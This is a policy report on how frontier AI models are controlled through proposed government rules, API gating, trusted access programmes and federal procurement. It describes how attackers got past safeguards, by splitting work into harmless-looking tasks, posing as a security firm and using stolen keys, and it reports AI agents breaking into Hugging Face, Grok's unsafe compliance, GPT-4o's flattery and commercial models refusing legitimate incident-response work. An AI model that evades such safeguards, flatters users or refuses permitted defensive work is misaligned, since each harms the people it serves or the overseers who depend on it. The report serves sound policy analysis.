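Many of the people who disagree about Fable want Congress to write rules. The Atlantic Council's proposal, the most detailed, would have the government publish the criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a fault must be and how much notice the company gets. CAISI would assess safety, and the export bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. In an emergency, the government would have 48 hours to send Congress a written finding of broad, continuing harm, and any order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

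The time limit would have made no difference to Fable, which returned after 19 days. A written finding would have mattered much more, because officials would have had to say whether Amazon's technique unlocked Mythos's full abilities or only a few known flaws, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests of weaker models. If the finding also had to show continuing harm, the government might have been unable to act, because no one had publicly identified a victim. That requirement may be too strict for a fault that could cause a disaster the first time somebody exploits it. A better rule would probably also let officials act on a serious risk of harm if they explain the evidence for it.

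The Atlantic Council also points out that companies may stop telling CAISI about flaws if doing so can lead to a ban. The government learned of the Fable bypass from a company that had invested in Anthropic, and the next investor to find one may tell only the developer. The council proposes a threshold for review that doesn't depend on what companies choose to report.

The Center for American Progress would add judicial review and possibly a way for Congress to overturn a restriction. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security, but members of both parties asked whether the bureau should spend more effort on writing clear rules and less on enforcement.

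A law that depended on written findings would also need staff to write them. The export bureau has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. CAISSI, which would have to determine whether a model was dangerous, gets about a thirtieth of the $301 million figure.

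## API gating: what a controlled interface sees and stops

API gating means using identity checks, filters, logs and bans to control who can use a hosted model through its interface, and for what. In 2025 and 2026 it helped developers catch spies, thieves and companies that were apparently copying their models, though often only after these users had taken much of what they wanted.

### One request through the gate

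Suppose a start-up sells a study app that passes biology students' questions to an OpenAI model, and one user asks how to make a virus spread more easily.

To build the app, the start-up needed an API key, a secret code that identifies its requests. A developer has to confirm a phone number to get a first key, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. OpenAI also verifies the identity of organisations that want some of its most advanced models. Singh reported in 2025 that this requires a government-issued ID, and that each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Verification doesn't guarantee access, because OpenAI reviews customers separately for some models.

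The start-up also has to follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which forbid weapons development and attempts to get around safeguards. But nobody at OpenAI has to approve the app before students use it.

When a user sends a question, a classifier rates how risky it is. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, and sends nothing if the question fails them. If the question gets through, the model can still refuse to answer.

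OpenAI may also want to know which user sent a request. A start-up using its API can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that identifies the user without revealing their name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes but doesn't require them.

If high-risk requests keep coming from the start-up's users, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the start-up's access to the model. Safety identifiers let OpenAI block just the user responsible. It can't currently undo such a block, but the user may get around it by opening a new account with the start-up.

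### Nine real flags among a thousand false ones

Suppose a million requests include ten harmful ones. The classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and, by mistake, 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore catches nine of the ten harmful requests, but it also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990. The chance that any one flag is real is:

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

The classifier is accurate by most standards, but harmful requests are so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct flags. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009% for half the flags to be correct.

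How much this matters depends on how the developer responds to a flag. If it only withholds the answer, it blocks one harmless request in a thousand, which may be acceptable for the sake of stopping nine harmful ones. If it closed accounts after a single flag, almost everyone it banned would be innocent. Staff could read the flagged requests first, but at five minutes each this would take about 84 hours for every million requests.

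Reviewing whole accounts works much better than reviewing single requests. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one account sends all ten harmful ones. If staff review only accounts with at least three flags, they will almost certainly find that account and only one or two innocent ones.

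That calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. In practice, a virologist or a security researcher may set off the classifier every day. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company's safeguards may sometimes flag legitimate security work, and customers who lose access can appeal. The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses one account. An attacker who spread the ten requests over ten accounts would probably never get three flags on any of them.

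### When OpenAI approved each application

OpenAI used to review every application before it went live. It opened its first API, for models in the GPT-3 family, in June 2020, and chose an API over open weights partly because it could withdraw access if a use turned out to be harmful. Its reviewers asked how open-ended and risky an application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. The review form also had fields for a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and growth plans, according to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for developers.

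OpenAI's review could change a product. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI might ask a developer to require log-ins, and that its staff sometimes tried out an application after launch. OpenAI turned down applications that were too open-ended, and would probably have turned down ChatGPT, because an application that let users send GPT-3 anything would have bypassed the other controls.

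Monitoring after approval had mixed results. In April 2021, OpenAI found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained that the filter blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help blog posts and passed them off as human work. He had no access to the API, so a PhD student ran the prompts for him. One post reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not stop Porr, who ended the experiment himself after about two weeks. Nothing in the text itself was objectionable, and OpenAI could not see from its servers that he was posting it without saying where it came from.

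By March 2021, according to VentureBeat, developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI ended the waiting list that November but still reviewed applications before they went live (OpenAI, 2021). On 25 October 2022 it began letting developers launch without waiting for a decision. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register applications. A forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company's explanation that monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse" and cause less friction.

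That may well have been true, since a developer can describe a harmless product on a form and then build something else. But OpenAI also dropped a requirement it could have kept. Its registration form from the transition let developers launch without waiting only if they sent a code identifying each end user, and those codes are now optional.

During the review era, OpenAI learned that it had prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that OpenAI had built its rules and detection mainly around political disinformation and malware. The company then stopped hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study found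 that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking.

This is a good reason to keep logs, because no committee would have expected medical spam to be the most common misuse. However, OpenAI could count only the misuse it noticed. Spam for a miracle cure is easy to recognise, but a propagandist's blog post may look as innocent as Porr's, so disinformation could have been more common than the company observed.

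### What developers caught in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts of misuse. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. The AI did 80–90% of the work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

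| Operation | Scale | How long it ran | What the attackers had already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored spying | About 30 targets | Start date not given; found in mid-September 2025 | Broke into a small number of targets |
| Russian spying | More than 20 organisations | Not given | Took over 300,000 national identity records and email from at least eight organisations |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Several companies, including about 200 customers of one supplier | Used one stolen API key for about three weeks | Took more than a terabyte of data from one company |
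| A French-speaking political hacker | European parties, media and think tanks | About a month | Took about 140,000 records, some with people's political opinions |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations | Not given | Took students' personal data from one company and citizens' records from a government agency |

After detecting the Chinese campaign, Anthropic took ten days to work out its full extent, banning accounts as it identified them and warning victims where appropriate. If the attackers had used downloaded weights, Anthropic would have had no logs to investigate and might never have learned of the victims.

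The gate still failed to prevent serious thefts, partly because the attackers had learned to look legitimate. In the Chinese campaign, they broke the work into small tasks that seemed harmless and told the model it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. A classifier that judges one request at a time is unlikely to catch this. Looking for patterns across requests helps, but patterns take time to emerge, and ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours.

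Stolen API keys make detection harder still. The thief's requests arrive under the name of a real customer who has already passed the identity check and pays the bill. The French-speaking hacker ran the whole campaign on stolen keys and mixed the requests in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic reports that the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into its systems.

Developers have also caught influence campaigns. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. It also banned a few accounts, probably from China, that had asked about US citizens and the locations of federal buildings. By then the operators had written emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. Some of the people OpenAI banned were also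 using social media accounts, which it could not close.

None of these reports can show what share of misuse a gate catches. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed. Its September report found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. This is mildly encouraging, although both were available for only part of the period.

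### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

Some customers want a model's answers so they can train a competing model on them, which is called distillation. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek's employees to a congressional committee.

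Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls, so it isn't a neutral source. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. But Anthropic gave specific grounds, including shared payment methods, matching traffic patterns, and technical data it traced to particular researchers.

An average of about 670 exchanges per account would not stand out, and a typical prompt might ask for careful data analysis. Only the repetition across thousands of accounts revealed the copying. Companies that resell access made it possible to use so many accounts, and one of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A few years earlier, an OpenAI employee had told Shevlane that only the company's biggest customers could copy a model this way.

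Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already collected millions of answers from Claude, and a ban could not take them back. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required companies that give others direct access to its models to get approval first. This restores part of the old application review, though honest resellers are the most likely to apply.

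### Access for people who need the risky answers

A security team may need to attack its own company's systems, and a vaccine laboratory may need to know what makes a virus dangerous. Filters strict enough to stop criminals will often block this legitimate work too. In trusted access programmes, developers vet users like these and give them a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

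Trusted access also makes the public filter more useful. If 600 of the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example came from security researchers and virologists, moving those users to a separate programme would leave 400. The share of flags that were real would rise from 0.9% to 2.2%. That is still low, but staff would have fewer than half as many flags to check.

OpenAI's programme for security work has two main levels. Approval for Daybreak Blue covers only a specific person or service, model and project. Daybreak Red needs separate approval and gives access to models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI doesn't let organisations in managed workspaces pass their access on to customers. It also accepts applications from biologists at approved organisations. Not all requests for restricted biological help are innocent. An Associated Press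 story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons.

For GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI puts in its highest risk category for cybersecurity, customers must also list the internet addresses they will use. A stolen key should therefore be much less useful from any other address. Criminals want this kind of access. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic tracked attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group failed, but outsiders did gain access to Mythos Preview.

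Overly strict controls can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems, its staff wanted an AI model to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the job with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran itself. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted open model in reserve. Commey suggests that developers could approve emergency responders in advance and log everything those responders do.

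### The same filters in a consumer app

ChatGPT also runs extra automated checks on biology and cybersecurity requests, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. But unusual requests are harder to spot in ChatGPT than in an API app built for one purpose, because the same person may ask ChatGPT about many unrelated subjects. Questions about viruses from an app for writing wedding invitations, for example, would clearly signal a problem.

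A business customer also has more to lose. A start-up that ignores OpenAI's warnings can lose its whole product, so it has a reason to identify the user who triggered them. When OpenAI bans someone from ChatGPT, no intermediary has a duty to keep that person out, and they can open another account without a phone number.

The API now has less of this advantage than it could. OpenAI stopped reviewing ordinary applications in 2022, so it may not know what an app is for. It also can't see the individual users of a start-up that sends no safety identifiers. Some API customers have also arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data, which makes later investigation harder. It is now mainly trusted access programmes that combine an approved purpose with an accountable customer.

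Neither version of the gate does much about everyday mistakes, such as a wrong dose in a discharge note that a doctor drafted with ChatGPT.

### When people can get the model elsewhere

A gate loses much of its value once people can get a similar model somewhere else. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and people Meta had not approved could download them.

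In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a capable reasoning model, for anyone to use, along with six smaller versions. It also offered R1 in its own free app. DeepSeek can still filter requests in the app, but *Beyond the Binary* notes that China's rules for such services focus on matters like content control and users' rights more than on testing for unexpected abilities. A person whom OpenAI has banned can switch to such an app in a minute, without owning a powerful computer. If DeepSeek did train on answers from American models, as OpenAI and Anthropic allege, then gaps in those companies' API controls helped produce this alternative.

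Open models are now close behind the best closed models. A 2024 estimate put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Commey reports that by July 2026, Britain's AISI had found that leading open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, a developer that launched a closed model in June could expect an open equivalent between October and January.

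Using an open model can also be cheap. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But AISI's longer tests covered only a handful of simulated networks, and the gap may be different in biology. Someone who can download a model may also be unable to run it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after it launched the hosted version, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A small-time criminal is unlikely to own those, though a hosting company could rent out access to the model.

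### Whom withholding delays

Commey uses a mathematical model to examine who loses time when a laboratory withholds an AI system that can help both attackers and defenders. Well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies, can steal or copy the system, or build a substitute. Defenders can also find a substitute, but may take longer. Opportunistic attackers have few alternatives and depend mostly on what is easy to get.

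Commey assumes that a group without a substitute has the same chance of finding one in every period. If λ is the group's rate of finding substitutes per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the system has usefulness q to the group, the extra ability that immediate release gives it at that point is, on average:

q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's main example, λ, the yearly rate at which a group finds substitutes, is 0.95 for well-resourced attackers, who wait just over a year on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17 months. After one year, release would have added 39% of the system's full usefulness to well-resourced attackers, 50% to defenders, and nearly 100% to opportunistic attackers with no other source. Withholding therefore holds back opportunistic attackers most and well-resourced attackers least. Whether it holds back defenders more than well-resourced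 attackers depends on which group finds substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for those attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders.

The full model compares four policies. For each, it adds up the benefits of access, then subtracts the harm from attacks and a one-off penalty for irreversibly releasing model weights. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions and records which policy does best in each.

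| Policy | Score in the main example (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards on open weights do well even though Commey assumes that skilled attackers can remove them, because they still deter many casual attackers. Controlled access is best in only 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those with the most. This makes sense because a gate is most useful against people who would struggle to get the same help elsewhere.

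The percentages depend on ranges that Commey chose, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. With wider ranges, the share for controlled access rises from 18.3% to 32.3%. Commey also assumes that open weights bring larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition, than controlled access does. Controlled access wins 31.5% of the time where that advantage is smallest and 6.5% where it is largest. Someone who doubts the benefits of openness could therefore accept Commey's algebra and still prefer controlled access.

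The model is more useful for judging a head start. In the main example, selected defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. With a nine-week head start, the same as the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable, a typical defender would finish before both the public release and the attackers' first substitute only about a third of the time. A full year would raise that to about 70%. The five-month average is an assumption, but a developer could replace it with real data on how quickly defenders deploy fixes.

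Commey lists several other quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers need to find a substitute and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Developers could start measuring the second by publishing how many customers appeal after losing access, how many appeals succeed, and how long customers wait.

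## Procurement by companies and governments

Procurement is the process by which an organisation assesses, contracts for and approves a product before its staff use it. Unlike API gating, which lets a developer refuse customers, procurement lets the customer refuse the product. Careful buyers can also test a model on their own work and look for the everyday mistakes that most outside testers of frontier models ignore. But many buyers skip this testing or find it hard to do well, and some have gone ahead with a product despite their own testers' warnings.

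### From requirement to approval

Suppose a US agency wants a model to summarise the medical records in disability claims. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance in April 2025 on how agencies should buy AI. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the steps in order.

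The agency first brings together staff who understand purchasing, security, privacy, law and disability claims. They decide what the agency needs, look at what is on sale, and work out whether the use is "high-impact", meaning the model's output would be a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. A summary that largely settles a disability claim would probably count as high-impact, so the agency would need more documentation from the vendor and more testing.

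The vendor then has to show that its service is secure. Many cloud services go through FedRAMP, a federal programme that assesses their security so that each agency can build on an existing assessment. The contract covers what the vendor may do with the agency's data, who owns the results, and how the agency could move to another vendor. Other laws can add duties, as HIPAA does when a hospital gives patient records to a vendor.

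Before signing a contract, the agency can try the model on old claims. OMB wants the test data to resemble the real records and to be unavailable to the vendor, so that the vendor can't tune the model to the test. After the agency signs, an official still has to authorise the system before anyone uses it, which can take months. The agency should then keep checking the model's performance until the contract ends.

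A security certificate is weak evidence about how a model will behave. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies got access to the GPT-5.6 models in early August through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had FedRAMP security authorisation. Weeks earlier, one of the models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack.

### Rules about data and rules about behaviour

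The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, issued a standard contract clause for AI in autumn 2026. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The table below combines its main terms, as described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), with OMB's guidance.

| Check | Where it comes from | What it is about |
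|---|---|---|
| Terms on government data, privacy, ownership and changing supplier | OMB guidance | Data and cost |
| Official authorisation before use | OMB guidance | Mainly security |
| Trial before the contract | OMB guidance, which encourages it | Behaviour |
| Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and admit uncertainty | GSA clause | Behaviour |
| Government's right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" | GSA clause | Behaviour |
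| Notice within seven days if a change weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful | GSA clause | Behaviour |
| Government's right to suspend the model at any time | GSA clause | Any reason |

The federal rules do cover a model's behaviour, but their strongest terms only give the government a right to test the model, so an agency could comply without ever testing it.

The seven-day notice addresses a weakness of consumer apps, which can change without the customer knowing. But it applies only to "material" changes, and the vendor has to recognise that a change is material. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to seem subtle, so under this rule it might have reported the model's flattery only after users complained. An agency that ran the same tests every week could have found the problem itself if one of those tests measured flattery.

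Buyers can also disagree about what counts as a fault. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". After two rounds of public comment, GSA removed most of that language from its clause but kept the right to look for unsolicited ideological content. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objected that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. An official could use it to reject a company for its politics. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for this than the drafts had.

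The clause also limits what the contractor owes if an agency ends an order because the contractor broke its terms. The contractor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order, the agency would have to pay any shutdown costs above $500,000.

### Microsoft's lawyers and Fable 5

Private buyers also reject models over data terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, or up to two years for content it flagged. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model within about two days, according to *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026). *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) describes the ban as temporary and attributes it to fears that sensitive information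 would be exposed in Anthropic's systems.

The original report came from The Verge, which relied on unnamed sources. IT之家's *消息称因数据留存新规，微软限制员工使用Claude Fable 5 AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of it, adds that Microsoft was already selling access to Fable to its customers while its lawyers were still reviewing the terms for staff. Employees could keep using the other Claude models, for which Anthropic retained no data.

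This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because each customer can decide what to do with its own data. But a small firm with no lawyers might reasonably have assumed that Microsoft would itself use any model in its catalogue.

Microsoft objected to a data retention rule that existed partly for safety, and none of these accounts suggests that it also objected to how Fable behaved. Anthropic kept the data to run new classifiers meant to stop people from using Fable for hacking, and stored records also help a developer trace an attack afterward. A buyer that insists on zero retention protects its secrets but makes misuse harder to investigate. Neither side was unreasonable, but a purchasing department has little reason to weigh the harm to investigations, since the victims of misuse would mostly be other people.

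The ban made little difference at first, because the export controls soon made Fable unavailable to everyone.

### Thirteen purchases and few written lessons

GAO studied 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. It chose the cases for variety, so they can't show how common any practice is, but they show how a review can fail to happen.

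An agency that writes its own requirements and awards a new contract has the best chance to set terms on testing. But senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that a contract under the usual federal rules can take two years, by which point they were "no longer purchasing innovation". In two years, ChatGPT could go through four models that each lasted as long as GPT-5.5.

Using an existing contract is quicker, but the buyer has to accept most of its terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters, and used an existing contract to meet its deadlines. It then found that it couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award.

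Organizations sometimes acquire AI without setting out to buy it, because it comes as part of other software. GSA acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. Because GSA had no requirement for the chatbot, it had no agreed standard for judging whether the chatbot worked. New York's schools had the same problem with AI features in software they already used. Even a good procedure for buying AI does little in these cases.

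A buyer that wants to test a model may not know how. Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists. At Veterans Affairs, the team buying a system to help decide benefit claims struggled to work out how to compare the bids. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet.

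The Pentagon's contracts for Maven, a programme that uses AI to find possible targets in aerial and satellite images, improved with practice. The first contracts had no clear requirements, so officials couldn't hold vendors to account. Later, officials tried several vendors' products under small contracts before committing to larger ones, and began adding performance measures to the terms.

Most of these lessons stayed with the people involved, although other agencies could have learned from them. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. In January 2023 it retired the software without putting it into full use, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The department was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention, but officials didn't record why this one had failed. FEMA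 staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

The four agencies did not collect lessons from buying AI because no policy required their officials to do so, although OMB wants agencies to share what they learn through a GSA website. Officials at all four said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. GAO recommended that each agency change its policies, and all four agreed.

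GSA also tries to spare agencies some of this work. Its USAi platform, launched in August 2025, lets federal staff use models from several companies, while GSA handles the purchasing and testing. According to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), GSA's Ryan Palmer argues that agencies otherwise solve the same problems "over and over and over again". He also argued that AI is advancing too fast for lengthy trials to be much use. That is a fair point if the vendor replaces the model during the trial, but someone still has to test how the new model handles tasks such as disability claims. Shared testing would help small agencies most, since they can't hire many experts, but it would also make them depend on GSA's judgement and on whether senior officials act on it.

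### What testers found in Grok and what officials did

The federal purchasing process for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is unusually well documented. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that GSA staff met xAI on 4 June 2025 and that a reseller's contract document was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". In July, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". GSA then announced agreements with other AI companies but not with xAI. Two people told Wired they believed the messages were the reason. GSA didn't confirm this and said that a model's absence was not "a final determination".

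The Pentagon, by contrast, awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million the same month. It also awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

GSA's safety team meanwhile began to test Grok. The agency's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The team tested a model with no standing instructions, then with ordinary ones, and then with ones meant to bring out bad behaviour. A safety board would judge the results. This was a sensible way to study the July failure, which followed a new instruction telling Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims.

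The team tried to reproduce the fault in Grok 3 and Grok 4 and find its cause. GSA's data office then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. In September, GSA announced that any agency could get Grok for 42 cents until March 2027, but it didn't add Grok to USAi, its own platform.

The testers' later findings were worse. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes a GSA team's report that Grok's failures went beyond rare cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra safeguards, Grok was too ready to do what people asked. According to Futurism's *Dark Horse*, a summary of the same investigation, these concerns reached the head of GSA, Ed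 Forst.

The report suggests that an agency buying Grok for 42 cents needed to add safeguards. This doesn't flatly contradict the September decision, because a model that is unsafe without safeguards may be acceptable with them.

Other reviewers had doubts too. In November 2024, the National Security Agency found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with some other models, including Claude. A team under Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, circulated memos questioning Grok's safety. Johnson resigned in February 2026, partly over such concerns, according to people who spoke to the Journal. Officials did find Grok good at playing an enemy in war games. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, and the government has not published the reviews.

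GSA kept Grok off USAi, largely because of safety concerns, but its staff were told to put xAI's logo on the site. GSA also continued to offer Grok to agencies. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing service, said GSA had followed its procedures and was determined "to keep it on schedule", apparently referring to GSA's catalogue of approved products.

The Pentagon went further in February 2026, reaching a deal to use Grok in classified systems while the model was under investigation abroad over sexualised images. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* notes that the officials' warnings came before the deal. The consumer group campaigns against federal use of Grok, but the Journal's account supports this order of events. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it normally tests new equipment, and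 requested the agencies' findings (Warren, 2026). By May, xAI was one of seven companies deploying AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The Pentagon may have tested Grok in secret and fixed any problems it found. A more visible consideration is that xAI had agreed to let the military use its model for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic had refused.

The Energy Department also started using Grok before finishing its checks. Branch (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* that staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons safety, were using Grok to answer questions and draft documents while the department listed its testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". Branch, who works for Public Citizen, considers this a breach of the government's own principles. A small pilot can be part of a test, but a nuclear laboratory seems a poor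 place to start one before the impact assessment is finished.

Few civilian agencies appear to have used Grok much. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses. Of the more than 400 entries that named a vendor, 234 involved OpenAI's technology, 33 Google's, 26 Anthropic's and three xAI's.

The count is less damning than it sounds because Grok's agreement began only in late September 2025, many entries list no vendor, and the inventory excludes the Pentagon. Government use of Grok may also have grown since the count. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) relies on a post that Musk shared in September.

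A Pentagon source told Reuters that Grok was "just not the best model out there", and staff could get its competitors for next to nothing, so safety review shouldn't get credit for the low number. In the clearest refusal, xAI lost a bid in April 2026 to build a product at Veterans Affairs because, according to one person familiar with the matter, the chatbot didn't meet the department's requirements.

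### Removing Anthropic

The US General Services Administration (GSA) removed Anthropic from its catalogue without any finding that its model was unsafe. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA took the company off both USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue through which agencies and other public bodies bought more than $52.5 billion of goods and services in the 2025 financial year. In its statement, GSA referred to standing with the president and to "alignment" and "trust", but did not mention any test of Claude.

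The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop dealing with it. A buyer is entitled to refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes, as Microsoft did with Fable. Judge Rita Lin accepted this in her ruling on 27 August, writing that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". But she found that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government had not given the company proper notice. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that she didn't believe officials really feared sabotage, partly because the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos in sensitive work.

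The dispute continued because the Pentagon had also relied on a second law, which covers security risks in federal purchasing generally. An appeals court upheld the designation made under that law on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found "ample support" for the designation, with one judge dissenting.

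Other agencies kept buying Claude. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). On 27 October GSA announced a new agreement that gives agencies 40% off Claude. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) describes the agreement as an expansion of the old one.

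Within about eight months, GSA had dropped Claude and signed a new deal for it, while still selling a model that its own testers had criticised. An outsider who treated GSA's catalogue as a list of safe models would have been misled. Removals would be easier to challenge if officials had to publish a reason for each one and say whether it was based on a test.

### The power to leave

Procurement still has an advantage over most of the other checkpoints. METR and Britain's AISI can tell a developer about a fault, but a buyer can refuse to pay until the developer fixes it, and needs no new law to do this. The Army turned down an AI system for its combat vehicles when the proposed licence would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Price is easier to judge than safety, but an agency with good test results could refuse an unsafe model in the same way. A mistaken refusal by one buyer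 also does less harm, because everyone else can still use the product.

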